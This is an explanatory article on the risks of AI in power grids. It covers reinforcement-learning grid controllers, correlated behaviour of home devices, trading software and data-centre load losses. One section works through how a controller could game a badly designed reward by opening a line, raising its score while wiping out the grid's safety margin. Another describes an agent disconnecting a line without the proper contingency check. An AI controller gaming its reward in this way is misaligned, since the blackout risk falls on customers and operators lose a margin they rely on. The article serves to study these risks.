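A reinforcement-learning controller repeatedly reads measurements from the grid, chooses an action and receives a reward. Training makes it more likely to choose actions that earn higher rewards.

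Researchers decide what the controller can observe. The main measurement is usually each line's loading as a share of its limit, and they may add voltages, demand, generator output and which lines are in service. In *Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026), the controller learned fastest and most steadily from line loadings alone. A controller that observes only line loadings could not have detected the rising voltage in Spain in 2025.

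Some controllers change generators' output or disconnect customers. Others change the layout of the network by opening or closing a line, or by splitting a substation so that the lines meeting there connect at two separate points instead of one. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) explains that changing the layout costs almost nothing, whereas asking power stations to change their output is expensive. Even a 14-bus test grid has 405 possible switching actions, or 203 without duplicates.

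The designer also writes the reward. It might be one point for every step in which the grid keeps running, or a score for spare capacity on the lines. The controller learns to maximise the sum

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward for the current step, r₁ the reward for the next, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is at most 1. At 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37 per cent of its face value.

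Developers train the controller in a simulator, because a controller that learns by trial and error causes many blackouts while learning. They usually use Grid2Op, a free software package from the French transmission operator RTE that simulates a grid in five-minute steps. Zetto and colleagues trained their controller for about 40 million steps, the equivalent of 380 years of operation.

### What have AI controllers achieved?

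RTE ran a competition called Learning to Run a Power Network every year from 2019 to 2023. The 2022 winner searched several moves ahead, as chess programs do. The 2023 winners combined reinforcement learning with hand-written rules. Programs that used no reinforcement learning also finished in the top three several times.

Zetto and colleagues tested a controller modelled on AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go, on the 14-bus grid from the first competition. Without intervention, the grid survived for about three days of a 28-day scenario on average. Their best controller kept it running for more than 27 days. A controller trained with an older standard method did much worse than leaving the grid alone, lasting about seven hours.

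Other researchers start with a disturbance and test whether a controller can stop it from spreading. *Counterfactual Action-Conditioned Graph Prediction for Cascading-Failure Mitigation in Power Systems* (Liu and Tian, 2026) tests a controller that can reconnect lines or change generators' output after one or two lines are disconnected. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Multi-Stage Cascading Failure Mitigation* (Meng, Xu and Zhu, 2025) tests a controller that sets every generator's output through up to three disturbances in a row.

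*Adaptive Line Switching for Cascade Mitigation in Power Systems* (Sami, Biswas and Naeini, 2026) describes controllers that could respond to the loss of two lines only by disconnecting more lines. This can help because power divides among all available paths, so removing one path can reduce the power on an overloaded line elsewhere. *AI-Driven Stabilization in Power Grids through Controlling Line Admittances* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) covers the first ten seconds after a line fault. Its controller adjusts how easily each line carries current.

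| Study | Test | Comparison | With the controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zetto and colleagues | 14 buses, 28-day scenarios | 10.5% of steps survived with no action | 98.4% |
| Liu and Tian | 14 buses, 90 scenarios | Grid failed in 53.3% with no action | 12.2% |
| Meng and colleagues | 118 buses, 1,000 scenarios | Grid survived in 97.0% with every generator at half output | 97.8% |
| Sami and colleagues | 118 buses, 100 scenarios | 102.3 lines lost on average with no action | 87.4 for the best of six controllers; 104.4 to 115.8 for the others |
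| Park and colleagues | Simplified British grid, 54 buses, 105 line faults | Frequency fluctuation with no control | 53% lower on average |

Meng and colleagues compared their controller with a rule that needs no AI. On the larger grid, the difference was eight scenarios in 1,000, which could be chance. They also acknowledge that most of the controller's actions were similar to each other. On their 14-bus grid, the controller led more clearly, by 95.5 per cent to 85.6 per cent.

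Sami and colleagues report the most worrying results for safety. Five of their six controllers made the average cascade on the 118-bus grid larger than taking no action would have, counting the lines that the controllers opened themselves. Three of the six also increased the demand lost. All six had reduced the average number of lines lost on grids with 39 and 57 buses, so success on a small grid was a poor predictor of success on the larger one. The researchers trained every controller for the same number of rounds, and the five that enlarged cascades might have improved with more training.

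Liu and Tian checked whether the controller caused failures in scenarios where the grid would have survived without any action. It caused none in 42 such scenarios, but this sample is too small to rule out a harm rate of up to about 7 per cent.

A controller that acts every five minutes could help only in the slow early phase of a cascade. Zhou, He and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Cascade Mitigation in Power Systems Using Influence Graph*, note that the stages of recorded cascades typically come 10 to 20 minutes apart. Such a controller would have had time to act in Ohio in 2003, but not in Spain in 2025, where the final stage took 78 seconds. Park and colleagues' controller is fast enough for a cascade like Spain's, but their model holds voltage constant, so they couldn't have tested it on an overvoltage cascade.

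### How a controller can use up the safety margin

Demand in the three-line city is 720 MW, so each line carries 240 MW and the grid has N-1 security. A controller opens one line because doing so raises its score. The other two now carry 360 MW each, which is below their 400 MW rating, so no alarm sounds. Then lightning disconnects one of them, all 720 MW moves to the last line, and that line trips, leaving the city without power. If the controller had not opened the first line, two lines would have remained after the lightning strike, enough to supply the city.

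The standard reward from the competitions could encourage this, depending on how the software counts open lines. Lautenbacher, Rajaei and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control*, give the formula, which squares each line's spare capacity and adds up the results. They measure capacity in amps, but megawatts show the same effect:

- With all three lines closed, the score is 3 × 160² = 76,800.
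- With one line open and left out of the sum, it is 2 × 40² = 3,200.
- With one line open and counted as having 400 MW to spare, it is 2 × 40² + 400² = 163,200.

If the software counts open lines in the last way, the controller learns that opening the line more than doubles its score.

A pass-or-fail reward gives the controller no incentive to protect the margin either. The controller earns the same point whether two lines or three supply the city, because the city has power either way. Zetto and colleagues' best controller used a pass-or-fail reward, which outperformed every reward that scored spare capacity. A controller with a composite reward, which scored cost, spare capacity and closeness to the usual layout, kept the grid running for at most 56 per cent of the scenario. Researchers who judge controllers by survival time therefore have a reason to leave margin out of the reward.

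Simulating random line failures during training doesn't necessarily fix this. Suppose opening the line earns an extra 0.05 points per step, a blackout loses 100 points, and another line fails in one step out of 10,000, or about once every five weeks. The lost margin lowers the expected score by 0.01 points per step, which is less than the 0.05 points gained, so even a perfectly trained controller opens the line. The designer would have to raise the blackout penalty above 500 points to prevent this.

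Lautenbacher and colleagues, some of whom work for the grid operators TenneT and 50Hertz, changed the reward to penalise controllers for frequent switching and for departing from the grid's normal layout, then disconnected lines at random. These controllers were 30 per cent more successful at preventing grid failure than a controller with the standard reward. But the grid had only five buses, and the researchers used two test scenarios. They also picked the best of several controllers for each comparison, which may account for some of the gain.

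A reward can also give too little weight to keeping customers supplied. Zhou and colleagues trained a controller to limit cascades by opening lines. It lost about one point for each further line outage, but only half a point if half of the remaining demand was cut off. In 1,000 test cascades on a 118-bus grid, the controller clearly reduced the number of line outages but only slightly reduced the demand lost. They attribute this to the low weight on lost demand.

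The margin can also disappear without the controller doing anything. Zetto and colleagues' standard design intervenes only when a line reaches 98 per cent of its limit. In the three-line city at 900 MW, every line is at 75 per cent, so this controller would do nothing, even though the next line failure would black out the city.

### Outages the controller never trained on

Distribution shift is hard to avoid during a cascade, because each outage changes the layout of the grid. A controller trained with all three of the city's lines in service may learn that opening line A safely moves power to lines B and C. If C is already out, the same action puts all the power on B. The controller's measurements may show that C is out, but it has no training examples of how that changes the effect of opening A.

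Researchers sometimes leave the hardest outages out of their tests. Park and colleagues excluded nine of the 114 lines in the British grid they studied because losing any one of them would split the network. Liu and Tian say they have not tested their controller under conditions that differ from its training data.

The five harmful controllers of Sami and colleagues failed under familiar conditions. The researchers generated both the 400 training cascades and the 100 test cascades by disconnecting two random lines in the same simulator. The experiment doesn't measure how much worse the controllers would do after a different kind of outage.

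### Bad or late measurements

An AI controller that acts on minute-old data can cause a disaster with an action that would have been safe a minute earlier. Suppose lightning disconnects line A while the city is drawing 720 MW, but the controller's data still list all three lines as in service. The controller opens line B, which would leave two lines in service if the data were current. Instead, line C has to carry all 720 MW.

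Some controllers depend heavily on accurate information about what has failed. Park and colleagues' controller takes the faulty line as an input and adjusts the rest of the grid accordingly. In 2003, MISO's model showed a tripped line as still in service, so a controller using that model would have adjusted the grid as if the line were working.

The experiments above provide no figures for this risk. Liu and Tian list measurement errors and communication delays among the conditions they have yet to test.

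### Conflicts with relays and other controllers

When the controller opens a line in the city at 720 MW, the power on each remaining line rises by half. If the voltage also sags, the extra load could set off the third zone of a relay, as heavy loading did in Ohio in 2003. The relay would then trip a line at only 90 per cent of its rating, so the controller would have caused the trip despite checking the line's rating correctly.

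Simulators used to train controllers usually have simpler protection. In Zhou and colleagues' simulator, a line below its limit never trips, and an overloaded line trips with a probability that rises from zero at 100 per cent of the limit to one at 150 per cent. A controller trained in this simulator can't learn to avoid actions that would trip a line's relay while the line is below its limit.

Reconnecting a line carries another risk. In one of Liu and Tian's scenarios, the most heavily loaded line was at 180 per cent of its limit, and their controller prevented a cascade by reconnecting a line that had been out of service. If a real line is out because it has touched a tree, reconnecting it can bring back the short circuit, so a controller for real grids would need data on why the line tripped before reconnecting it.

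Two controllers can also take actions that are safe separately but not together. If the city's controller opens line A while a neighbouring company's controller opens line B, each may have calculated that two lines would remain, when only one does. The results above don't measure these conflicts, and Liu and Tian list different protection settings among their untested conditions.

### Handing control back to people

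A controller that stops when it can't find a safe action leaves the operator to take over with little time left. With the 98 per cent threshold of Zetto and colleagues, a line would already be close to its limit when the controller started searching for a remedy. If the search failed, the operator would first have to work out which lines the controller had opened.

The operator may not notice that the controller has stopped working. The controller in Zhou and colleagues most often took no action, which is sensible if it should act only with good reason. But a crashed controller also does nothing, much like FirstEnergy's stalled alarm program in 2003. A regular signal confirming that the controller is running would reveal a crash, but it would not reveal bad decisions by a controller that is still running.

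The risk also depends on the fallback, the simpler method or safe state that takes over when the AI fails. If the fallback is to leave the grid as it is, a controller that fails after opening one of the city's lines leaves the city without N-1 security. Reconnecting the line would restore that security if the line is healthy.

These studies tested controllers without human operators, so they don't measure how often a handover would fail. Lautenbacher and colleagues penalized frequent switching and unusual layouts. This might make a handover easier, because the operator would take over a more familiar grid.

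### Can a safety checker block dangerous actions?

Engineers often propose a separate program that tests each of the controller's actions and blocks unsafe ones before they reach the grid. Zhou and colleagues recommend a fast check of this kind for high-stakes actions. The protection it gives depends on what it tests. The table shows three possible tests applied to the controller that opens one of the city's lines at 720 MW.

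| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the action overload a line immediately? | Allowed: 360 MW on each of two lines |
| Does it leave a customer or power station on a single line? | Allowed: two lines remain |
| Would one further line loss cause an overload? | Blocked: 720 MW on a 400 MW line |

The second test resembles a rule in *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025), which removes such layouts from the controller's options in advance. The rule takes no computing time during an emergency and prevents a single outage from cutting off a customer who depends on one line. But it doesn't check whether the remaining lines can carry the load.

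*Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* (2025) describes a controller that applies the third test to its own actions. It shortlists ten actions, simulates each one with a further line out of service, and chooses the action with the lowest loading in the worst case. If all ten would lead to an overload after another loss, it drops this test and chooses the action that works best if no more lines are lost. That may be the most sensible choice at the time, but the protection lapses when the grid is under the most strain. The test also leaves out one line, because losing it always starts a cascade within three steps.

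A checker can guarantee at most that no single failure on its list will overload the grid after the controller's action, and only if its model matches the real grid and nothing changes before the action takes effect. A checker with the same outdated list of lines as the controller would approve the controller's mistake, and one that uses DC power flow would miss voltage problems.

An inaccurate checker can also block the action that would have saved the grid. In the scenario with a line at 180 per cent, Liu and Tian's controller compared eight options. It predicted that the highest line loading would be between 173 and 177 per cent whichever it chose. In fact, reconnecting one line brought that loading down to 87 per cent, and the other seven options led to a cascade. The controller still chose correctly because it ranked that option slightly above the rest. A checker that used the same predictions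 and blocked every overload would have rejected all eight.

Even an accurate checker has to replace a bad action with something else. If it replaces the action with doing nothing, the grid may still black out, as it did in 53.3 per cent of Liu and Tian's scenarios. Stricter limits can also remove useful options. Zetto and colleagues got better results from a list of 203 actions than from a list of 82 selected for N-1 security, although the longer list could include actions that leave less margin.

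Thorough checking also takes time. On a grid with 1,000 lines and generators, testing ten actions against the further loss of each line or generator requires 10,000 calculations. If each takes a hundredth of a second, one processor needs 100 seconds, which is longer than the final stage of the Spanish cascade. A hundred processors could finish in one second, but checking every pair of losses would multiply the work by about 500. A checker is therefore much more useful for planned switching, or early in a slow cascade, than once relays have started tripping lines every few seconds.

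### Language-model agents with grid tools

A language-model agent can act in more varied ways than a reinforcement-learning controller. If a controller chooses from a fixed list of 203 actions, engineers can test each one separately, though not every sequence. An agent can combine any commands its tools accept, so nobody can list everything it might do.

Suppose an operator asks an agent to take one of the city's lines out of service for repair while demand is 720 MW. The agent runs a power-flow calculation, finds 360 MW on each remaining line, reports that nothing is overloaded and disconnects the line. The calculation is correct, but the agent should have run a contingency analysis, which would have shown that losing another line would black out the city. Grid-Mind's agent chose the right tool 84 per cent of the time. At that rate, an agent making three independent choices would get them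 all right only 59 per cent of the time.

The evidence on agents that control equipment is indirect, because Grid-Mind's figure comes from connection requests, not live switching, and CAISO's agents only analyse and advise.

Engineers can limit the danger by choosing which tools to give the agent. An agent that can read measurements and run simulations, but has no switching command, can't open a line by itself. If it has that command, every order needs to pass a safety check before reaching the equipment, because an agent that has the check only as another tool might never use it.

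## How could many automated devices destabilise a grid together?

A single home car charger, battery, heat pump or rooftop solar system is far too small to destabilise a national grid, so operators don't study what would happen if one failed. But countries have hundreds of thousands of these devices, and any that share a setting, supplier, price signal or forecast can all switch on or off at the same moment. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, and it can happen even when each device works as its maker intended.

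### What if 100,000 car chargers start together?

A typical home electric car charger draws 7 kW. If 100,000 start at the same moment, demand jumps by 700 MW, which is more than the output of the Eastlake 5 generating unit that tripped in Ohio in 2003.

A sudden rise in demand lowers the frequency just as an equal loss of generation would. Britain's grid operator, NESO, plans for a future largest loss of 1,800 MW (*Frequency Risk and Control Report*, 2025). The British grid should therefore survive 100,000 chargers starting at once, but about 257,000 would match the planned loss. If a power station producing 1,800 MW trips just as 100,000 chargers start, the shortage is 2,500 MW, which exceeds the planned loss.

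The frequency at first falls at a rate of

P × f / (2E)

where P is the sudden shortage in megawatts, f is the normal frequency and E is the energy stored in spinning machines, in megawatt-seconds. With NESO's figures of 1,800 MW and 90,000 megawatt-seconds, the rate is 0.5 Hz per second, the fastest fall that NESO plans for. With 700 MW and the minimum of 120,000 megawatt-seconds that NESO adopted in June 2024, it is about 0.15 Hz per second. The frequency would then take more than three seconds to fall from 50 to 49.5 Hz, which gives fast batteries time to respond.

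Far fewer chargers could use up a local network's safety margin. The three-line city draws 720 MW and can safely draw up to 800 MW. If 12,000 chargers start together, demand rises to 804 MW and the city loses its N-1 security.

### Why does a tiny correlation matter?

Like independent errors in wind forecasts, the variation in chargers' demand mostly cancels out if drivers plug in independently. Suppose *n* devices each have a power use with standard deviation σ, and the correlation between any two is ρ (rho). The standard deviation of their total is

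σ√(n + n(n−1)ρ)

The first term under the root comes from each device's own variation, and the second comes from pairs of devices that vary together. A group of 100,000 devices has about 10 billion pairs, counting each pair twice, so the second term can be larger than the first even when the correlation is very weak.

Suppose each charger runs 10 per cent of the time. The average total is 70 MW, and σ is 2.1 kW.

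| Correlation between any two chargers | Standard deviation of the total |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.66 MW |
| 0.00001 | 0.94 MW |
| 0.01 | 21 MW |
| 1 | 210 MW |

Raising the correlation between chargers from 0 to 0.01 makes the variation about 32 times larger. If the chargers are independent, a group ten times as large varies about a third as much relative to its average. With a correlation of 0.01, adding more chargers no longer helps, and the variation stays at about 30 per cent of the average.

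The standard deviation can be small even when the worst case is large. Suppose the chargers are independent except that a shared signal switches them all on in one half-hour out of 1,000, or about once every three weeks. The correlation is then only about 0.009 and the standard deviation about 20 MW, but demand jumps by 630 MW when the signal arrives. An engineer who measured the chargers for two weeks might miss the signal and find no correlation.

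### Germany's 50.2 Hz problem

Solar panels connect to the grid through inverters, which convert their output to alternating current. German rules for low-voltage networks used to require these inverters to disconnect when the frequency reached 50.2 Hz. This made sense locally, because an unusual frequency is a sign that a fault has cut off a neighbourhood from the main grid, and solar systems that keep running after such a fault leave the neighbourhood's wires live.

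By 2012, about 14,000 MW of German solar capacity was set to disconnect if the grid frequency reached 50.2 Hz, according to ENTSO-E's *Assessment of the System Security with Respect to Disconnection Rules* (2012). The continental grid normally prepares for a sudden loss of 3,000 MW of generation (ENTSO-E, *Dispersed Generation Impact on CE Region Security*, 2014). On a very sunny day, a surplus of power large enough to push the frequency to 50.2 Hz could have disconnected several times that amount, turning the surplus into a severe shortage.

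The frequency rarely gets that high in normal operation, but it did in one of the islands that formed when the European grid split in 2006. In 2012, ENTSO-E concluded that the same event would by then have ended in a total blackout, because much more solar power was in use. If the frequency had risen slowly, small differences in the inverters' measurements and delays might have kept some of them connected. Nobody had designed the inverters to differ in this way, and ENTSO-E said the effect needed further study.

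*Study on the 50.2Hz problem* (2011), a presentation by FNN, a German forum on network technology, proposed refitting about 315,000 systems totalling about 9,000 MW. Some inverters would reduce their output gradually as the frequency rose. Others would get disconnection thresholds spread at random across inverter types. Neither remedy requires the devices to communicate.

Changing so many devices was slow. According to pv magazine (2014), the involvement of network operators, owners, installers and manufacturers delayed the upgrade of some 90,000 medium-sized systems. In 2014 ENTSO-E calculated that the continental grid could tolerate about 6,000 MW of installed capacity with the 50.2 Hz setting. It expected 8,182 MW to remain even after Germany and Italy had finished their programmes.

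Germany had a similar problem at low frequency. According to *Grid-related ancillary services*, a page from the German economics ministry (BMWi), plants totalling 27,000 MW would have shut down if the frequency fell to 49.5 Hz, when the grid would already be short of power. The ministry planned to require the operators of about 21,000 facilities to change their settings.

The same inverters can steady the grid with different settings. Since 2018, European rules have required solar inverters to reduce their output in stages, and Clean Energy Wire reports that this has sometimes helped stabilise the frequency.

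### The Blue Cut Fire

On 16 August 2016, the Blue Cut wildfire reached a group of high-voltage lines in southern California and caused 15 short circuits. One of them, at 11:45, lasted about 0.04 seconds before relays cleared it. Solar plants across the region stopped producing 1,178 MW, even though the fault had not cut any of them off from the grid, according to NERC's *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017).

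About 700 MW of solar power disconnected because inverters misread the grid's frequency. The short circuit had distorted the voltage wave, and the inverters measured a frequency below 57 Hz, at which they were set to disconnect within a hundredth of a second. The actual frequency never fell below 59.867 Hz, even after the solar power was lost. About 450 MW more paused because the voltage had dipped below 90 per cent of normal.

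NERC's *Inverter-Based Resource Disturbance Analysis* (2018) covers 26 solar developments with inverters from ten manufacturers. Many of the manufacturers interpreted a NERC standard to mean that inverters had to trip instantly at 57 Hz. NERC recommended clarifying that the standard only permitted them to disconnect. Buying devices from several companies therefore doesn't guarantee that they will behave independently if the companies all follow the same rule. The same could be true of AI products from different companies that rely on the same weather forecast or training data.

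Engineers looking for similar events found 11 between August 2016 and May 2017, including four on the day of the fire. The manufacturers proposed a short delay so that inverters would ignore a brief distortion, but large groups of solar plants kept stopping together. NERC's *900 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2018) describes the loss of about 900 MW in Southern California in October 2017, and NERC's *2023 Southwest UT Disturbance Report* (2023) covers another widespread loss in Utah in April 2023. Power stations in Spain also disconnected together in 2025, and data centres can do the same.

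### Prices that change on the hour

Electricity markets sell power in blocks of time, such as an hour. Demand changes gradually, but many generators change their output when a new block begins, so supply and demand briefly diverge. In 2012, ENTSO-E partly attributed regular frequency swings below 49.9 Hz and above 50.1 Hz to these block schedules. The swings happened mainly in the early morning and the evening, when demand was changing fastest.

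ENTSO-E found that ordinary schedule changes could raise the grid's frequency by up to about 0.15 Hz, leaving less margin for real faults. If a direct-current link exporting 2,000 MW failed, that would add about 0.135 Hz. The grid could withstand either event alone, but together they could push the frequency past 50.2 Hz, the level at which the German inverters disconnected.

Smart tariffs, which change the price of electricity through the day, could produce similar jumps in demand. In *Review of NESO's frequency containment provisions*, a report for the British energy regulator Ofgem, Bell (2026) recommends investigating tariffs that make many loads switch at the start of a trading period. He also recommends studying subsidised generators that lose revenue when prices stay negative for several periods in a row, since this could give many of them a reason to stop at once. He does not claim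 that either effect has caused a blackout.

### Random delays

*The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* require British smart chargers to wait a random time of up to 600 seconds before they start, stop or change their rate. If 100,000 chargers receive the same signal to start, demand rises by about 1.2 MW per second over ten minutes instead of jumping by 700 MW. Chargers must also support delays of up to 1,800 seconds, which would slow the rise to about 0.4 MW per second.

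The delay slows the rise in demand but doesn't reduce it. Power stations still have to supply another 700 MW ten minutes later, and the city supplied by three lines still loses its N-1 security when 12,000 chargers are running. Drivers can also override the delay.

The delay also doesn't apply when a charger is providing a demand-response service, in which customers change their consumption to help the grid. An emergency service would be much less useful if it started up to ten minutes late. But if a company running such a service sends a wrong command to all its chargers, the random delay won't stagger their responses. The regulations also require companies to be able to change the maximum delay remotely, so a faulty update could shorten it on many chargers at once.

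Bell suggests small random delays as one remedy for smart tariffs in general. The delays could help with other devices that respond to prices, such as home batteries and heat pumps.

### How could AI synchronise home devices?

Ordinary timers can synchronise devices if many owners set them to midnight. AI could do the same without anyone choosing the time. If a trained program in each home picks the cheapest hour to charge a car, and the programs all use the same price forecast, most will choose the same hour. Each customer saves money, but no program accounts for the effect of so many cars charging at once.

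Home batteries can cause a bigger jump than chargers of the same size because they can switch from supplying power to drawing it. If 100,000 batteries are each supplying 5 kW and all start charging at 5 kW, the grid loses 500 MW of supply and gains 500 MW of demand, a total change of 1,000 MW.

Pausing many heat pumps at once can cause a jump in demand when they restart. Suppose 100,000 heat pumps draw 3 kW each when running, and on a cold day each runs 40 per cent of the time. Their average combined demand is 120 MW. A program pauses them for an hour to avoid a high price, and the houses cool down. When the pause ends, nearly all the heat pumps run at once and demand approaches 300 MW. If the program measures demand only during the expensive hour, it will appear to have reduced the strain on the grid.

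Software updates are another shared cause. A company can replace the model overnight in every battery it manages, so an error that testing missed would reach all of them at once. Bell recommends that the industry make sure controller software is reliable and manage updates properly.

A shared forecast can also be wrong. *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (2025), a briefing from the International Society of Automation, describes an invented case in which an AI assistant uses a machine-learning forecast to recommend a higher limit for a car-charging station. An operator accepts the advice, and the station overloads the local power line, which disconnects. The forecasting error causes the overload because the charging software does not check its plan against live grid measurements. The briefing recommends connecting the software to those measurements so that the operator would learn of the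 problem sooner.

AI can also spread out demand. RAND, an American research institute, describes simulations of a very cold week in Europe in which AI moved some electricity use to cheaper times of day. This had little effect on prices, but it increased energy reserves and prevented sharp fluctuations in demand. A second type of AI, which adjusted heating and cooling in commercial and industrial buildings, more than doubled reserves and cut average costs by about 10 per cent.

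Whether AI steadies demand depends partly on what it optimises. A program that minimises one household's bill is not designed to avoid hours that other households have chosen. One that plans for a whole neighbourhood can stagger chargers' starting times to keep the total below the local limit, but it also controls more devices, and a mistake in it would affect all of them.

### Could trading software trigger a cascade?

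Trading software decides when large batteries and virtual power plants buy and sell electricity. It can affect the grid without authority to switch lines, because a trade commits someone to produce or consume power at a particular time.

Suppose 20 companies each own a 100 MW battery. They use different trading programs but buy forecasts from the same service. The service predicts that prices will be lowest at 13:00, so all 20 programs start charging their batteries then. Demand jumps by 2,000 MW, more than the largest loss that NESO plans for. None of the companies could have predicted this from its own 100 MW trade. Requiring batteries to change output gradually would help, as would giving the grid operator each battery's schedule in advance.

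Trading programs can also react to one another through the price. Suppose 50,000 small batteries charge more when electricity is cheap and less when it is expensive. In one half-hour they charge at 100 MW above their average. This raises the price, so in the next half-hour they charge at 50 MW below average. The price then falls, and they charge at 25 MW above average. Each swing is half as large as the last, so demand soon settles.

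Now suppose 120,000 batteries use the same program instead of 50,000, so their combined response to each price change is 2.4 times as strong. After charging at 100 MW above average, they drop to 120 MW below, then rise to 144 MW above. The swings keep growing until the batteries reach their limits. The program was stable with 50,000 batteries, so a successful trial with a small number of devices is weak evidence that a much larger number will be safe.

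Prices can also mislead a program about local conditions. If a whole region has a single price, strong wind far away can keep the price low while the lines into the three-line city are nearly full. Some markets set local prices that reflect congestion, which would give the program better information. But even a local price can be out of date if a line has failed since the market last calculated it.

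These are arguments about what could happen, not accounts of real events.

### What happened in RAND's simulated power market?

*AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025) tests what happens when more companies on a grid adopt AI. It adapts a published game in which generators decide how much power to produce and load aggregators, which buy power on behalf of consumers, decide how much to take.

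A generator's payoff falls as its production cost rises, while an aggregator's payoff rises as it serves more demand. Every player also receives a large penalty when total supply and total demand differ, so each player's payoff depends partly on what the others do. The researchers combined the benefits, costs and penalty into a single score for social welfare.

In each round, the program picks one player at random to change its decision. A network fault may prevent the player from doing so. Otherwise it chooses action *a* with a probability proportional to

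exp(T × u(a))

where u(a) is the payoff from that action. If T is high, the player nearly always takes the best action, and if T is low, it chooses more randomly. Bad choices are rare but possible.

The researchers did not train any AI systems. They gave some players one of four advantages that AI might provide:

- They could consider every possible action, while other players could consider only small changes to their current decision.
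- They got more frequent turns.
- They were half as likely to lose their network connection.
- They had a higher T, so they chose the best action more often.

The researchers tested each advantage separately with one to 12 AI players of each type, and ran 50 simulations of 1,000 rounds for each combination. Only the wider choice of actions led the grid to a worse equilibrium.

With three AI players of each type, welfare rose quickly and stayed high. With six or more, it rose even faster, but then fell to a much lower level in a growing number of simulations. The table gives approximate scores, with those closer to zero being better.

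| Situation | Welfare score |
|---|---|
| One or three AI players of each type could consider every action | −15,000 |
| All players could make only small changes | −970,000 |
| The worse equilibrium | −4,500,000 |

Tapia and colleagues attribute the fall to the size of the mistakes. Suppose a generator that can choose any output makes a rare bad choice and cuts production by 500 MW. If the other players can change by only 10 MW per turn, they need 50 turns to make up the difference, and some of them may make further mistakes in the meantime. A player limited to small changes can make only small mistakes, which the next few players can correct.

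RAND's public article about the work says that operators without AI struggled to make sense of the others' unexpected moves, but the model doesn't represent such confusion. In the working paper, the players without AI steadied the grid because their limited options kept their mistakes small.

The result is suggestive but weak evidence about real grids. The researchers could not fully reproduce the original game's results. In their version, every player could consider every action, and many simulations settled into the worse equilibrium before the researchers added any AI advantage. The danger may therefore come from the particular algorithm the players used to choose actions, and Tapia and colleagues expect some other algorithms to perform better. RAND published the study as a working paper without formal peer review.

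The game also measures welfare, not blackouts. It has no power lines that can overload or relays that can trip, so a low score could mean an expensive mismatch between supply and demand without any cascade.

Tapia and colleagues recommend limiting the actions available to AI or keeping it out of critical positions. When they limited every player to small changes, their simulations settled at a stable level, but the score was more than 60 times as far below zero as the best results. They suggest that somewhat looser limits might improve the score, but they did not test how loose the limits could be before the grid became unstable.

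## Could AI data centres set off a cascade?

The computers that run AI use a lot of electricity, and their demand can change much faster than that of a factory or a town. Automatic equipment in a data centre can disconnect it from the grid in a fraction of a second. If a brief voltage dip makes many data centres disconnect together, the grid suddenly has too much generation, and frequency and voltage rise. In July 2026, data centres in Virginia removed about 3,800 MW of demand in this way. Training AI models could also set off oscillations on the grid, because thousands of processors start and stop in step and make power demand swing repeatedly, but there is much less evidence for this danger.

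Data centres also reduce the safety margin by adding demand. PJM expects its peak demand to grow by 32,000 MW between 2024 and 2030, and data centres to account for 30,000 MW of that, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*. Planners can prepare for this growth, but operators get no warning of a sudden disconnection.

### Northern Virginia, July 2024

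At about 19:00 on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester, which protects equipment from voltage surges, failed on a 230 kV line and caused a short circuit. According to NERC's *Incident Review*, published in January 2025, relays correctly disconnected the line, and its controls then tried to reconnect it three times from each end. Utilities use automatic reconnection because many faults are brief, but this one was permanent, so each attempt caused another short circuit and voltage dip.

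| Dip | Time after the first | Duration | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 seconds | 42 milliseconds | The arrester fails |
| 2 | 0.5 seconds | 66 milliseconds | Both ends reconnect together |
| 3 | 15.9 seconds | 58 milliseconds | End A reconnects |
| 4 | 21.3 seconds | 50 milliseconds | End B reconnects |
| 5 | 76.2 seconds | 66 milliseconds | End A reconnects again |
| 6 | 81.7 seconds | 59 milliseconds | End B reconnects again |

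During the dips, voltage in the area fell to between 25 and 40 per cent of normal. The grid lost about 1,500 MW of demand, all of it from data centres. The data centres' own protection systems had moved them to backup power, and the utility's equipment disconnected none of the load.

How long a data centre stays on backup depends on its design. In the most common designs, batteries take over at once, and the load returns to the grid soon after the voltage recovers. Other sites use a flywheel that keeps the power on while a diesel engine starts, and staff usually must switch them back by hand. Some data centres also count voltage dips. After a set number within a set time, typically three within a minute, they move to backup and stay there until someone reconnects them.

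Most of the lasting loss came from data centre load that was set to disconnect after three dips within a minute. About 1,260 MW disconnected at the third dip, 16 seconds after the first, and did not return for hours. If the line's controls had left more than a minute between one round of reconnection attempts and the next, no minute would have contained three dips, but the line would have taken longer to restore after a temporary fault.

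Frequency rose to 60.047 Hz and took about four minutes to return to normal. Voltage rose to 7 per cent above normal, and operators lowered it by disconnecting capacitor banks, which supply reactive power. NERC concluded that neither rise was dangerous. But the operators had not anticipated the loss of demand, because planners had traditionally prepared for large losses of generation.

### The larger event of July 2026

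A similar event in the same area removed about 1,500 MW of load in February 2025, according to PJM. The largest so far happened on 22 July 2026. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) presents preliminary findings from PJM and Dominion, the local utility. At 07:56 a conductor pulled free from its fitting on a 230 kV line, apparently because improperly tightened bolts had made the joint overheat. As before, relays worked correctly and data centres switched to backup power during the reconnection attempts.

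The initial loss was 2,970 MW, and the resulting high voltage made data centres disconnect another 1,099 MW. Demand in Dominion's area fell by about 3,870 MW in total, or 22 per cent. The timings are still uncertain. Dominion puts the second loss at 07:57:40, but PJM's readings show that its total demand had already dropped by 3,779 MW at 07:56:45.

Some capacitor banks disconnected automatically because of the high voltage, and operators took further action to lower it. Frequency peaked at 60.092 Hz. PJM reduced generation and brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes, while the rules allow 30. The data centres returned to the grid within half an hour.

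Neither NERC nor Dominion separates AI from other computing in these figures, so AI's share of the lost demand is unknown. Automatic controls following fixed rules, not AI, switched the data centres to backup power.

### How close did these events come to a cascade?

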